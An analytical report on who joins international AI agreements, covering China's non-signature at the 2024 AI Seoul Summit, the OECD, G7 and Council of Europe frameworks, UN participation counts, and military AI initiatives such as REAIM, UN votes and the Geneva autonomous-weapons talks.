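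Other accounts also describe a smaller meeting. CSIS thought attendance was down, but considered this normal for an event billed as a "mini summit". Yang's report for the state-owned China Daily, *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (2024), also noted that fewer countries took part than at Bletchley. Among these sources, only *The Future of the AI Summit Series* places the full Bletchley group in Seoul.

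Counting only the 18 signatories on the Japanese list does not change the result of the democracy test, since eight of them were rated below Free, the same proportion as 12 of 27. It does make the signatory list weaker evidence about the Global South, because the Japanese list includes neither of the two Latin American signatories and only one of the three African ones, Rwanda. The names of Chile, Mexico, Kenya and Nigeria are evidence that their governments accepted the text, but weak evidence that they influenced it.

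### China's part in the summit

China had signed at Bletchley, although its place there was already awkward. The British hosts did not list China among the "like-minded" participants on the second day and declined to say why. But China's science ministry then announced that Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui had attended a ministerial meeting that day. The Japan Times (2023) reported that China was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph.

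Reports differ on why China was absent from the leaders' online session at the Seoul summit. Alabama Public Radio (2024) reported the South Korean presidential office as saying in advance that China did not plan to take part, which suggests that Beijing chose to stay away. But The Korea Times wrote that the hosts had not invited China to the session. In The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*, an official explained that the hosts had discussed invitations "mainly among those who attended last year's summit". China had attended that summit, so the official presumably meant the leaders' part of it.

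For the ministers' session, however, Son (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable*, quotes a presidential official as saying that China had accepted an invitation. The Korea Times expected a "ranking official" from Beijing but gave no name. After the summit, the British press release confirmed that China had taken part in person, with representatives of its government, civil society, universities and leading companies, but it did not name the delegate either. The Japanese ministry lists China among the governments and Tencent, the Chinese internet company, among the firms.

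One Chinese participant did publish what he told the ministers. Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and was one of ten academic and civil society organisations at the summit. Tse spoke in the session on safety, which also covered the work of the existing safety institutes. He called for:

- international "red lines" for intolerable risks, drawing partly on the Bletchley Declaration
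- continuous testing for early warning signs, by a network that covers every major centre of frontier AI development
- shared plans for what to do when a model crosses a risk threshold, such as more safety research or mandatory human oversight

Tse added that at least one government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were already testing models for threats such as cyberattacks. His proposals resemble what the ministers adopted and are stricter in places. But Concordia AI is not part of the Chinese government, so his remarks don't show what the official delegation thought of the statement.

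Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large language models, was among the 16 firms that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. China's officials did not sign the Ministerial Statement the next day, but the government evidently had not stopped a prominent company from accepting risk thresholds in an international document.

### What officials said about the signature

On the day of the statement, Landi (2024) reported in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* that China had joined the talks but had not signed, and gave no reason. The British and South Korean hosts said very little about it. In its press release, the British government listed the signatories, said that China "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety" and looked forward to "continued engagement", but did not mention that China had not signed. Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's science minister, spoke of what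 27 nations and the EU had achieved and did not mention China in his published comments.

South Korea's presidential office hoped that continued engagement could lead to Chinese leaders taking part in future summits, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*. The same article mistakenly states that Chinese representatives signed the ministerial statement. China is not on the statement's own list or on the lists that the British and Japanese governments published.

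Among Chinese sources, the China Daily report covered Zhipu AI's pledge and named every party to the leaders' Declaration, but did not mention that China had not signed the ministers' statement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a detailed review of the previous year, likewise mentions the Seoul summit only in connection with Zhipu AI's commitment.

China accepted the invitation, attended the session and did not join the statement. None of these British, South Korean, Japanese or Chinese accounts contains an official reason for its not joining, though Beijing may have given one in private or in a Chinese-language statement. The accounts also don't establish that China's delegate received the final text and turned it down.

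Some later accounts go beyond those facts. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) says that China refrained from signing the Seoul Declaration but did not rule out taking part in future. However, the Declaration was the leaders' text, and the hosts had given China no opportunity to sign it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) is more careful, and its interpretation is reasonable, but it is still an inference. It takes China's absence from the intergovernmental statement as a sign of "some limitations" to the Bletchley consensus, but Zhipu AI's commitment as a sign that Chinese companies were still engaged.

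### Possible explanations in the text

The statement's wording makes two obvious explanations for China's missing signature look weak. One is that China objected to the human rights language. The statement refers to human rights and to international human rights law, but China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which also contains a commitment to protect human rights and fundamental freedoms.

The severe risks are also unlikely to be the reason China didn't sign, because the Chinese government was evidently willing to discuss them, at least in its own documents. Premier Li Qiang had called human control over AI a red line at Davos in January 2024. In September, four months after Seoul, a Chinese standards committee published a framework that covered biological and cyber misuse and loss of control. Concordia AI's review describes both the remark and the framework.

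China may have been less willing to work out thresholds with foreign governments. Its own demanding rules already required developers to register public chatbots and image generators, assess their safety and give regulators access to the model before release. Concordia AI counted 238 registrations in 2024. These rules focus on political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Joint thresholds and "credible external evaluations" could have brought outside expectations into an area that the government controls closely. The Bletchley text carried less of that risk because it repeatedly allowed for national circumstances.

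The summit's format may also explain why China did not sign. The ministers say they are building on priorities "discussed on day 1 of the AI Seoul Summit", and they expect to cooperate through AI safety institutes, the subject of the leaders' annex. By signing, China would have endorsed the follow-up to a leaders' session that had excluded it. Seventeen of the 27 signatories had also been outside that session and signed anyway, so exclusion alone cannot explain China's missing signature. But China's government sees itself as one of the two leading AI powers, and it might well have minded being excluded more than Chile or Switzerland did.

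The reason may also have been procedural. China's delegate may have lacked the authority to sign, or the government may not have approved the text in time. The public accounts neither support this explanation nor rule it out.

China backed other joint AI texts before and after Seoul. Two months before the summit, it co-sponsored a US-led resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly, and in the same month as the summit it held its first intergovernmental talks on AI with the United States. It signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. It is therefore more likely that China objected to something particular about Seoul than that it decided to leave the summit series.

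### Brazil and Ireland

Brazil and Ireland are also missing from the list, though their absence attracted much less attention. The Japanese ministry does not name either country among the main participants, and neither the British press release nor the statement mentions them. If they stayed away, they belong with the states that did not take up a place. If *The Future of the AI Summit Series* is right that the whole Bletchley group came to Seoul, they attended without signing, as China did. Judging by the attendance figures, it is more likely that they stayed away.

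Five EU members (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) signed in Seoul separately from the EU, and Ireland had signed alongside the EU at Bletchley. This suggests that governments did not treat the EU's signature as a full substitute for their own, although Ireland may have thought its own was unnecessary in Seoul because the EU had signed.

Brazil has no such stand-in. Its departure took the largest Latin American country off the list just as Mexico joined.

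## The OECD, G7 and Council of Europe agreements

The OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU) have each produced an AI agreement, and all three present themselves as communities of shared values. They differ greatly in how strictly they test for those values when a country wants to join an agreement. Egypt has accepted the OECD's AI principles, as has Brazil, which did not join the Seoul Ministerial Statement, whereas any one party to the Council of Europe's convention can block an applicant.

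### The OECD principles and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD's AI principles are a non-binding recommendation, and a country can adhere to them without going through the organisation's long process for joining. The main values requirement for adherents is therefore a principle in the text that people who build and use AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) counts all 38 OECD members, ten non-members and the EU as adherents to the OECD AI Principles. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) names nine adherents from the "Global Majority", its term for economically marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Eight of the nine are Latin American: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico, which are OECD members, and Argentina,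 Brazil, Peru and Uruguay, which are not. The ninth is Egypt, also a non-member.

Egypt adheres to the OECD AI Principles even though Freedom House rates it Not Free. Its adherence suggests that a government can endorse democratic values in an OECD text without practising them. Non-members that adhere to the principles have no vote in the OECD Council, which wrote them and revised them in 2024.

In 2019, China, India and Russia accepted similar wording as members of the G20, which adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

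In the Global Partnership on AI, government representatives and outside experts run working groups together. Governments that join commit to the OECD principles. India and Mexico were among the founding members.

The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that in 2024, under India's chairmanship, the members called for more low- and middle-income countries to join. Morocco decided to join after that year's ministerial meeting in Belgrade. The ITU treats this as a sign that the outreach is working, but one new member is weak evidence. Morocco is a monarchy that Freedom House has long rated Partly Free, so the members evidently did not insist on full democracy.

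The partnership and the OECD have since combined their AI work. India therefore takes part in the partnership without being a member of the OECD.

### The G7's Hiroshima Process

The G7 governments (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) adopted the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct in October 2023. The G7 has no application procedure, so in practice no other state can become an author.

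Other governments can support the G7's principles by joining the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions. The G7 had finished the principles six months earlier. AI companies can take part separately through a voluntary OECD-linked reporting framework, in which they describe how they manage risks.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only one of the three agreements that is a binding treaty. A state that ratifies it must keep its public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The state must also assess risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, and maintain independent oversight. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to AI used to protect their national security.

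#### Who negotiated it

All 46 member states and the EU could take part in the talks. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), ministers also admitted interested non-European states "sharing the values and aims of the Council of Europe". Eleven joined: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay.

These eleven had no vote, but their influence varied. Hoxtell, who interviewed participants, found that the United States and the European Commission dominated the negotiations. China, India and Russia were absent. Russia had lost its seat in the Council after invading Ukraine, but it is unclear whether China or India ever asked to take part.

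#### How a state joins

Council members, the EU and the eleven outside negotiators can sign the convention and then ratify it. Everyone else needs an invitation. The Council of Europe (2025) sets out the steps in a guide for applicants:

1. The government writes to the Council's Secretary General, normally through its foreign minister.
2. The Council's staff consult all 46 members, along with any outside states that are already parties.
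3. A group of national representatives examines the request and passes it to the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body.
4. The Committee decides whether to invite the applicant. Every party to the convention must agree.
5. The invited state has five years to deposit its accession papers in Strasbourg. The convention binds it from the start of the month after a further three months have passed.

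An outside state must also help to pay for the monitoring of the treaty.

Any state may apply to join the convention, but each new ratification adds another government with a veto over applicants, so Hoxtell's description of it as "universally open to accession" is too generous. In the preamble (Council of Europe, 2024), the signatories speak of extending cooperation to "other States that share the same values", and a party could easily cite that phrase when refusing an applicant.

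Under Article 23 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, the parties may restrict a state's participation after it joins if the Council has expelled that state for serious violations of the Council's basic principles. They can take similar measures against a party that is not a Council member if the Committee of Ministers breaks off relations with it on comparable grounds.

No country can be invited to join yet, because the Committee can issue invitations only after the convention enters into force. That requires five ratifications, including at least three from Council member states.

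#### Signatures and ratifications

In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories:

- Council of Europe members: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
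- states outside the Council: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay

The EU signed on behalf of its 27 members, so the signatures cover 47 states, of which 42 are European. The group is limited more by region than by alliance, since Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine belong to neither NATO nor the OECD. Among Council of Europe members outside the EU, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed.

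The EU is the only party to have ratified the convention. It did so on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a Council member state, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. The convention would still not enter into force if the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel all ratified, because they are not member states either. If enough member states ratified in December 2026, it would enter into force in April 2027 at the earliest.

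Okolo and Raji found that no Global Majority country had signed the convention by July 2025, although five Latin American states (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay) had helped draft it. Uruguay signed on 2 September 2025, before their chapter appeared in January 2026. The other four had still not signed in late October 2026, nor had Australia or the Holy See. The Council had already judged all six to share its values, so the shared-values test cannot explain why they have not signed.

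More developing countries may follow. Hoxtell reports that the committee behind the treaty has focused its outreach on Latin America and Africa, and that Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Ecuador and Ghana, as well as South Korea, have shown interest in becoming observers. Observer status would not make these states parties to the treaty, and none of them can accede yet.

The slow pace has several plausible causes. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) ("Easy to sign, harder to keep") reports an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments gain a good reputation by signing a binding treaty but can put off most of its obligations by not ratifying, though they must still avoid defeating its purpose. Portfolio adds that ratification may require new domestic laws, and that entry into force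 would start regular meetings where the parties review one another's conduct. Hoxtell thinks it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under President Trump.

### The UN count: 7 states in everything, 118 in nothing

In the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI counted how many states took part in seven initiatives from outside the UN:

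- the OECD AI principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention (2022–2024)
- the Global Partnership's ministerial declaration (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024)

Seven states took part in all of them and 118 in none. The remaining 68 took part in at least one.

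| UN regional group | States | In at least one | In none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 22 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 8 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 6 | 48 |

The seven states that took part in all seven initiatives are the G7 members. No other state could have done so, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, which only G7 members could join. Two more states took part in the other six. Judging by the membership lists, they were Australia and Türkiye, so not all of the most active states were rated Free.

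The figure of 118 is much better evidence of exclusion. Almost nine in ten African states took part in none of the seven initiatives, while every Western state took part in at least one. But the figure does not show that all the participants were Western allies, since China counts as one through the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration.

The total also depends heavily on what the advisory body counted. It left out regional agreements such as the African Union's AI strategy, and it did not count states as participants just because they belonged to the EU or the African Union. It also excluded the UN's own texts, including two General Assembly resolutions and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. UNESCO has 194 members, so adding that recommendation alone would have reduced the 118 to almost zero. The sample contains no military agreements or Chinese-led initiatives, and it ends in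 May 2024.

Each initiative has equal weight as well. Two years of treaty drafting count for as much as one signature on a summit statement.

According to draft slides with the same count on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the 118 include nine of the top 60 AI nations. Most of the absent states are therefore not major AI producers. That weakens the argument that their absence leaves dangerous development ungoverned, but not the complaint that AI will affect them and they had no say.

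### Should entry depend on shared values?

Supporters of a values test can argue that a human rights treaty means little if governments that reject human rights may join it. Such a government could report that its courts and oversight bodies were independent, vote on how the parties interpret the text, and gradually weaken the treaty. Hoxtell reports that Biden administration officials wanted like-minded democracies to agree on what democratic states should and should not do with AI. They also saw the convention as a tool in the contest with China.

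These officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that China and other states with poor human rights records could join only by accepting limits on their own security services. But EU governments had insisted on exempting national security from the EU's AI Act, and the Commission had no mandate to include it in the convention. The negotiators therefore gave up an obligation by which every applicant's conduct would have been judged. The main safeguard is now the parties' veto over new members, which depends as much on whether they trust an applicant as on its conduct.

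A treaty that starts with a small group can also attract more countries later. The Council's earlier conventions on cybercrime and data protection both gained support outside Europe, and Okolo and Raji note that eight non-European countries signed the latter. If the AI convention gains similar support, its narrow initial group of signatories will matter less.

Critics doubt that selective groups can achieve even their own aims. The United Nations advisory body argued that leaving states out makes it harder to write compatible rules, make AI safe globally and reach a shared understanding of the science. It also argued that governments with different values might notice threats that like-minded ones miss. It found that the main initiatives paid little attention to subjects that matter to unrepresented regions, such as access to computing power, training data and the use of AI in armed conflict.

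Allowing outsiders to sign later only partly answers this criticism. The United Nations body doubted that later signing would bring in enough countries quickly enough. Okolo and Raji want developing countries to help originate agreements rather than sign finished ones. The Council of Europe did better by that standard than the OECD or the G7, because it included five Latin American states in the drafting.

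The convention's history also counts against the defence that states with shared values agree more easily on demanding rules, because these negotiators divided over the most important ones. The United States, with support from Canada, Japan and Britain, refused binding rules for private companies. The final text requires each party to address the risks from companies, but lets it choose between applying the treaty's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". Several EU governments accepted a weaker text in the hope of attracting more signatories, but the treaty's membership is still not very wide.

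A values test is easier to justify for this convention than for agreements on dangerous AI capabilities. Governments can improve their own courts and oversight without China's participation. But a developer in a non-participating state could ignore limits on what advanced models may do, and the United Nations body concluded that such red lines would be enforceable only with global support. Excluded governments can also now join WAICO, which China founded and which has no values test.

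## Agreements on military AI

The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence, and the Seoul texts of May 2024 cover commercial and publicly available models. Governments have handled military AI separately, through a summit series called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a declaration sponsored by the United States, and the United Nations. Membership follows a different pattern in military AI. China endorsed the first REAIM document, the United States declined to endorse the latest one, and at the UN the United States now votes with Russia and North Korea against resolutions that most of its allies support.

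### Three summits and their signatories

The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023. The summit grew out of a 2021 motion in which the Dutch parliament asked the government to work on a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The summit produced a non-binding call to action rather than a treaty. According to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), 60 countries signed it, including the United States. China also endorsed it.

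South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in September 2024, four months after the separate AI Seoul Summit, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. According to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), 61 states endorsed the resulting Blueprint for Action. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) puts attendance at 96 states, so about 35 attended without endorsing it, although most news reports said 30. China, India and Israel were among the states that attended but did not endorse. The hosts did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024).

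The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries there, 35 endorsed its Pathways to Action at the summit, but the United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. Three weeks later the count had reached 40, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute. The official list, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had 45 names by July 2026. The United States and China are not on it, nor are India, Israel and Russia.

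Like the list of ministers in Seoul, the group of 45 states consists mainly, but not entirely, of US allies. Twenty-four belong to NATO, and Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea have their own defence treaties with the United States, which makes at least 28 allies. The United States itself declined to join. Thirty-one of the 45 are members of the Council of Europe. But the group also includes Türkiye, which Freedom House rates Not Free, as well as Pakistan, Morocco, Ghana, Kenya and Senegal.

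Five EU members are absent: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia and rely heavily on American protection. Several delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about transatlantic relations had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements, which could explain these absences. But two months earlier, all five had co-sponsored a UN resolution on military AI that the United States voted against, so deference to it can't fully explain their absence.

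### What changed between The Hague and Seoul

Almost any government could have accepted the Call to Action issued in The Hague (REAIM 2023). In its 25 paragraphs, the endorsers mostly "recognise", "stress" and "invite". They commit to working to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions made with military AI, support safeguards and human oversight, and invite states to write national strategies. They note that militaries may fall behind if they adopt AI too slowly and may cause inadvertent harm if they adopt it without enough testing. The Call to Action does not mention nuclear weapons or any other specific kind of weapon.

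The Blueprint is more specific. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024) names five uses of AI that deserve particular attention: weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Its endorsers call for human judgement and control over the use of force, and they encourage effective legal review procedures. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* quotes Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, as saying that The Hague had been about shared understanding and that Seoul was a move towards action.

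Paragraph 5 of the Blueprint drew the most attention. In it, the endorsers oppose using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction and call it especially crucial to keep humans in control "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

The word "informing" makes the passage broader than a promise that a human will launch the weapons. It plausibly covers the systems that help leaders judge whether they are under attack, so a government that wanted to use AI heavily in early warning would have a reason to be careful. The passage is limited, though, because it describes nuclear decisions as sovereign and, like the rest of the Blueprint, sets no penalty for states that ignore it.

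| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing states | About 60 | 61 | 35 on the day, 45 by July |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Declined |
| China | Endorsed | Declined | Declined |
| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Human control of actions critical to their use | Not mentioned |
| Human role | Responsibility and oversight | Judgement and control over the use of force | AI should support human judgement, not replace it |
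| Legal review of AI weapons | Not mentioned | States encouraged to develop procedures | States invited to conduct reviews |

Two other passages in the Blueprint may have put China off. The Blueprint calls for strong controls to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI. China was already subject to American restrictions on advanced chips and could have read this as support for more of them, even though the Blueprint adds that controls should not undermine fair access to AI for non-military purposes. The Blueprint also acknowledges the US Political Declaration by name, whereas in The Hague governments had only welcomed "initiatives by states" in general.

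Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) drops the nuclear passage and the phrase about control over the use of force. It emphasizes management: testing before deployment, audit trails, clear chains of command, training for operators, and a national focal point such as a chief responsible AI officer. It also recommends that states consider crisis-communication arrangements to prevent unintended escalation. The endorsers warn that fast advances, including artificial general intelligence or even superintelligence, may outpace the methods for checking that systems are safe.

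An expert commission set up by the first summit had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear use. RSIS finds the omission from the 2026 text unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals, and it notes that all of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risk. This does not fully explain the omission, since three nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France, had endorsed the Blueprint with the nuclear passage in it. Britain, France and Pakistan then endorsed the 2026 text without it. The United States declined the 2026 text even though it was softer on nuclear weapons than the Blueprint it had accepted in 2024, so the change of government in Washington probably mattered more than the wording.

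### The reasons governments gave

China gave no public reason for declining the Blueprint. At a press conference the next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning described China's principles as prudence and responsibility, AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance and multilateralism. The transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), does not mention the document itself. Fox News (2024) also noted that Mao had not explained the decision. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment, according to the AFP story that Fortune published as *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

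Ma Shengkun, who led the Chinese delegation, came closest to explaining why China did not endorse the Blueprint. Ma told the summit that countries, especially major powers, should respect others' security concerns, avoid misperception and prevent an arms race. Ma also recommended risk assessment and staff training, which the Blueprint's supporters would be unlikely to dispute. *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reported these remarks and accused Reuters and other foreign media of hyping the lack of endorsement.

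The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that some observers suspect China wants to remain free to compete with the United States in military AI. The foundation also suggests that Beijing prefers UN-led frameworks to agreements it sees as dominated by the West. China's later behaviour at the UN better supports the second explanation.

The foundation gives no reasons for India and Israel, but their positions in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons may help explain the matter. In 2025 both had reservations about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" and asked whether it would require such control at every stage of design, deployment and use, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The Blueprint has a similar requirement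 for appropriate human involvement in "development, deployment and use".

In A Coruña, the Chinese delegation again set out principles without explaining its decision not to join the declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that Li Chijiang, a senior arms control official, spoke of "human-centered" military AI and of prudence. The Reuters report gives no official American reason for declining either. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Brekelmans described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves when their adversaries do not.

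Kenya is due to host the next summit in April 2027. The latest document has fewer supporters than either of the earlier ones, but it places greater demands on the people who buy, test and operate military AI systems.

### The US Political Declaration

The United States began promoting its own non-binding text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at about the time of the first REAIM summit. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, not including China or Russia. The United States sponsors this coalition, whereas middle powers started and still run REAIM, and it would have been odd for China to join the US-sponsored coalition while refusing REAIM.

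The declaration's standing under the Trump administration is unclear. In a June 2025 report summarised by Bruun and colleagues, UN Secretary-General António Guterres still listed it among the main state-led initiatives, but also recorded the view that efforts outside the UN could fragment the rules and weaken more inclusive talks. Since then the United States has voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI and declined to endorse the A Coruña text, which covers much of the same ground as the declaration. These decisions do not withdraw the American endorsement of the declaration, but they make its 58 signatures poor evidence of what the United States now supports. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, goes further and argues that both great powers are abandoning initiatives meant to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare.

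### Votes at the United Nations

UN votes are a better test of exclusion than summit lists because every member state can take part and any refusal is recorded. The General Assembly has voted on two sets of resolutions. Austria has led those on autonomous weapons since 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, have sponsored broader ones on military AI since 2024.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly called for informal talks in New York on autonomous weapons (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). AlgeriaTech reports that 166 countries voted in favour and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The United States voted for that resolution but against the next one a year later.

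| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Against | Probably for |
| Negotiations on autonomous weapons, October 2026 (committee vote) | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against | Abstained |

The United States, Russia, Belarus, Burundi, Israel and North Korea opposed the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. The same states, except Belarus, which abstained, opposed that year's resolution on military AI. Bruun and colleagues think the American change of position probably reflects the new administration and other factors, including geopolitical tension and objections to the text. In October 2026 the opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

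Bruun and colleagues do not list China among the states that opposed the military AI resolution or abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. It did take part in the vote on autonomous weapons the same day, which makes a vote in favour more likely. If it did vote in favour, China backed a UN text from the two governments that founded REAIM, after declining to endorse the Blueprint at the REAIM summit in Seoul. That would be some evidence that Beijing objects to REAIM as a forum more than to the subject. China's abstentions on autonomous weapons are harder to interpret. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, speaks of a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

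These majorities cut across alliances. The sponsors of the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons included Belgium and New Zealand as well as Cuba, Venezuela and Kazakhstan, while NATO members Poland and Türkiye abstained, as did China and Iran. The main division is between a few states, several with advanced militaries, and almost all others.

### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

A General Assembly resolution cannot create binding rules on weapons, so governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties meet in Geneva. They decide by consensus, so a single party can block a decision.

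A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. They finished on 5 September 2026 with a text that defines these weapons, and all 128 parties accepted it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the final report significantly watered down, but also found that a record number of states wanted to negotiate binding rules.

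The parties met again on 16 November to decide what to do next. Russia immediately blocked the agenda by objecting to the participation of observers, including the EU and civil society groups. Early on 21 November, the conference agreed that the experts should spend two more years developing an international instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

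The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules but negotiated differently. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the talks, while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept. A Ukrainian summary of that coverage, РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень* ("Russia did not lift its objections"), also describes how the two countries had worked in parallel earlier in the autumn to remove from the draft a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. The United States wanted five years for the next stage, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a German report.

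Other governments' positions also did not follow the usual blocs. The Guardian reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement, while China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol or were ready to. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year. Germany's position is less clear than this suggests, because its foreign ministry told German journalists that it was willing to negotiate a binding protocol if all parties could accept one, but did not rule out something weaker.

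China risked little by being open to negotiations while Russia and the United States were certain to object. A vote for negotiations in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, would be stronger evidence of China's intentions, but China has abstained there.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one. The two assessments are compatible because the parties have committed to writing a text, which they had avoided for more than a decade, but any one of them can still block its adoption in 2028.

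### American and Chinese promises on human control

Alongside their governments' wider talks on AI safety, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had declined the Blueprint two months earlier, when GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* noted that the White House had disclosed an earlier Chinese refusal to commit to limits. Beijing evidently accepted the principle by November, at least in a bilateral statement. The Lima wording was also narrower than the Blueprint's, since it covered the decision itself but not the actions that inform it.

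Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing over the mandate. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the claim to Bessent and does not quote a joint text or a Chinese official.

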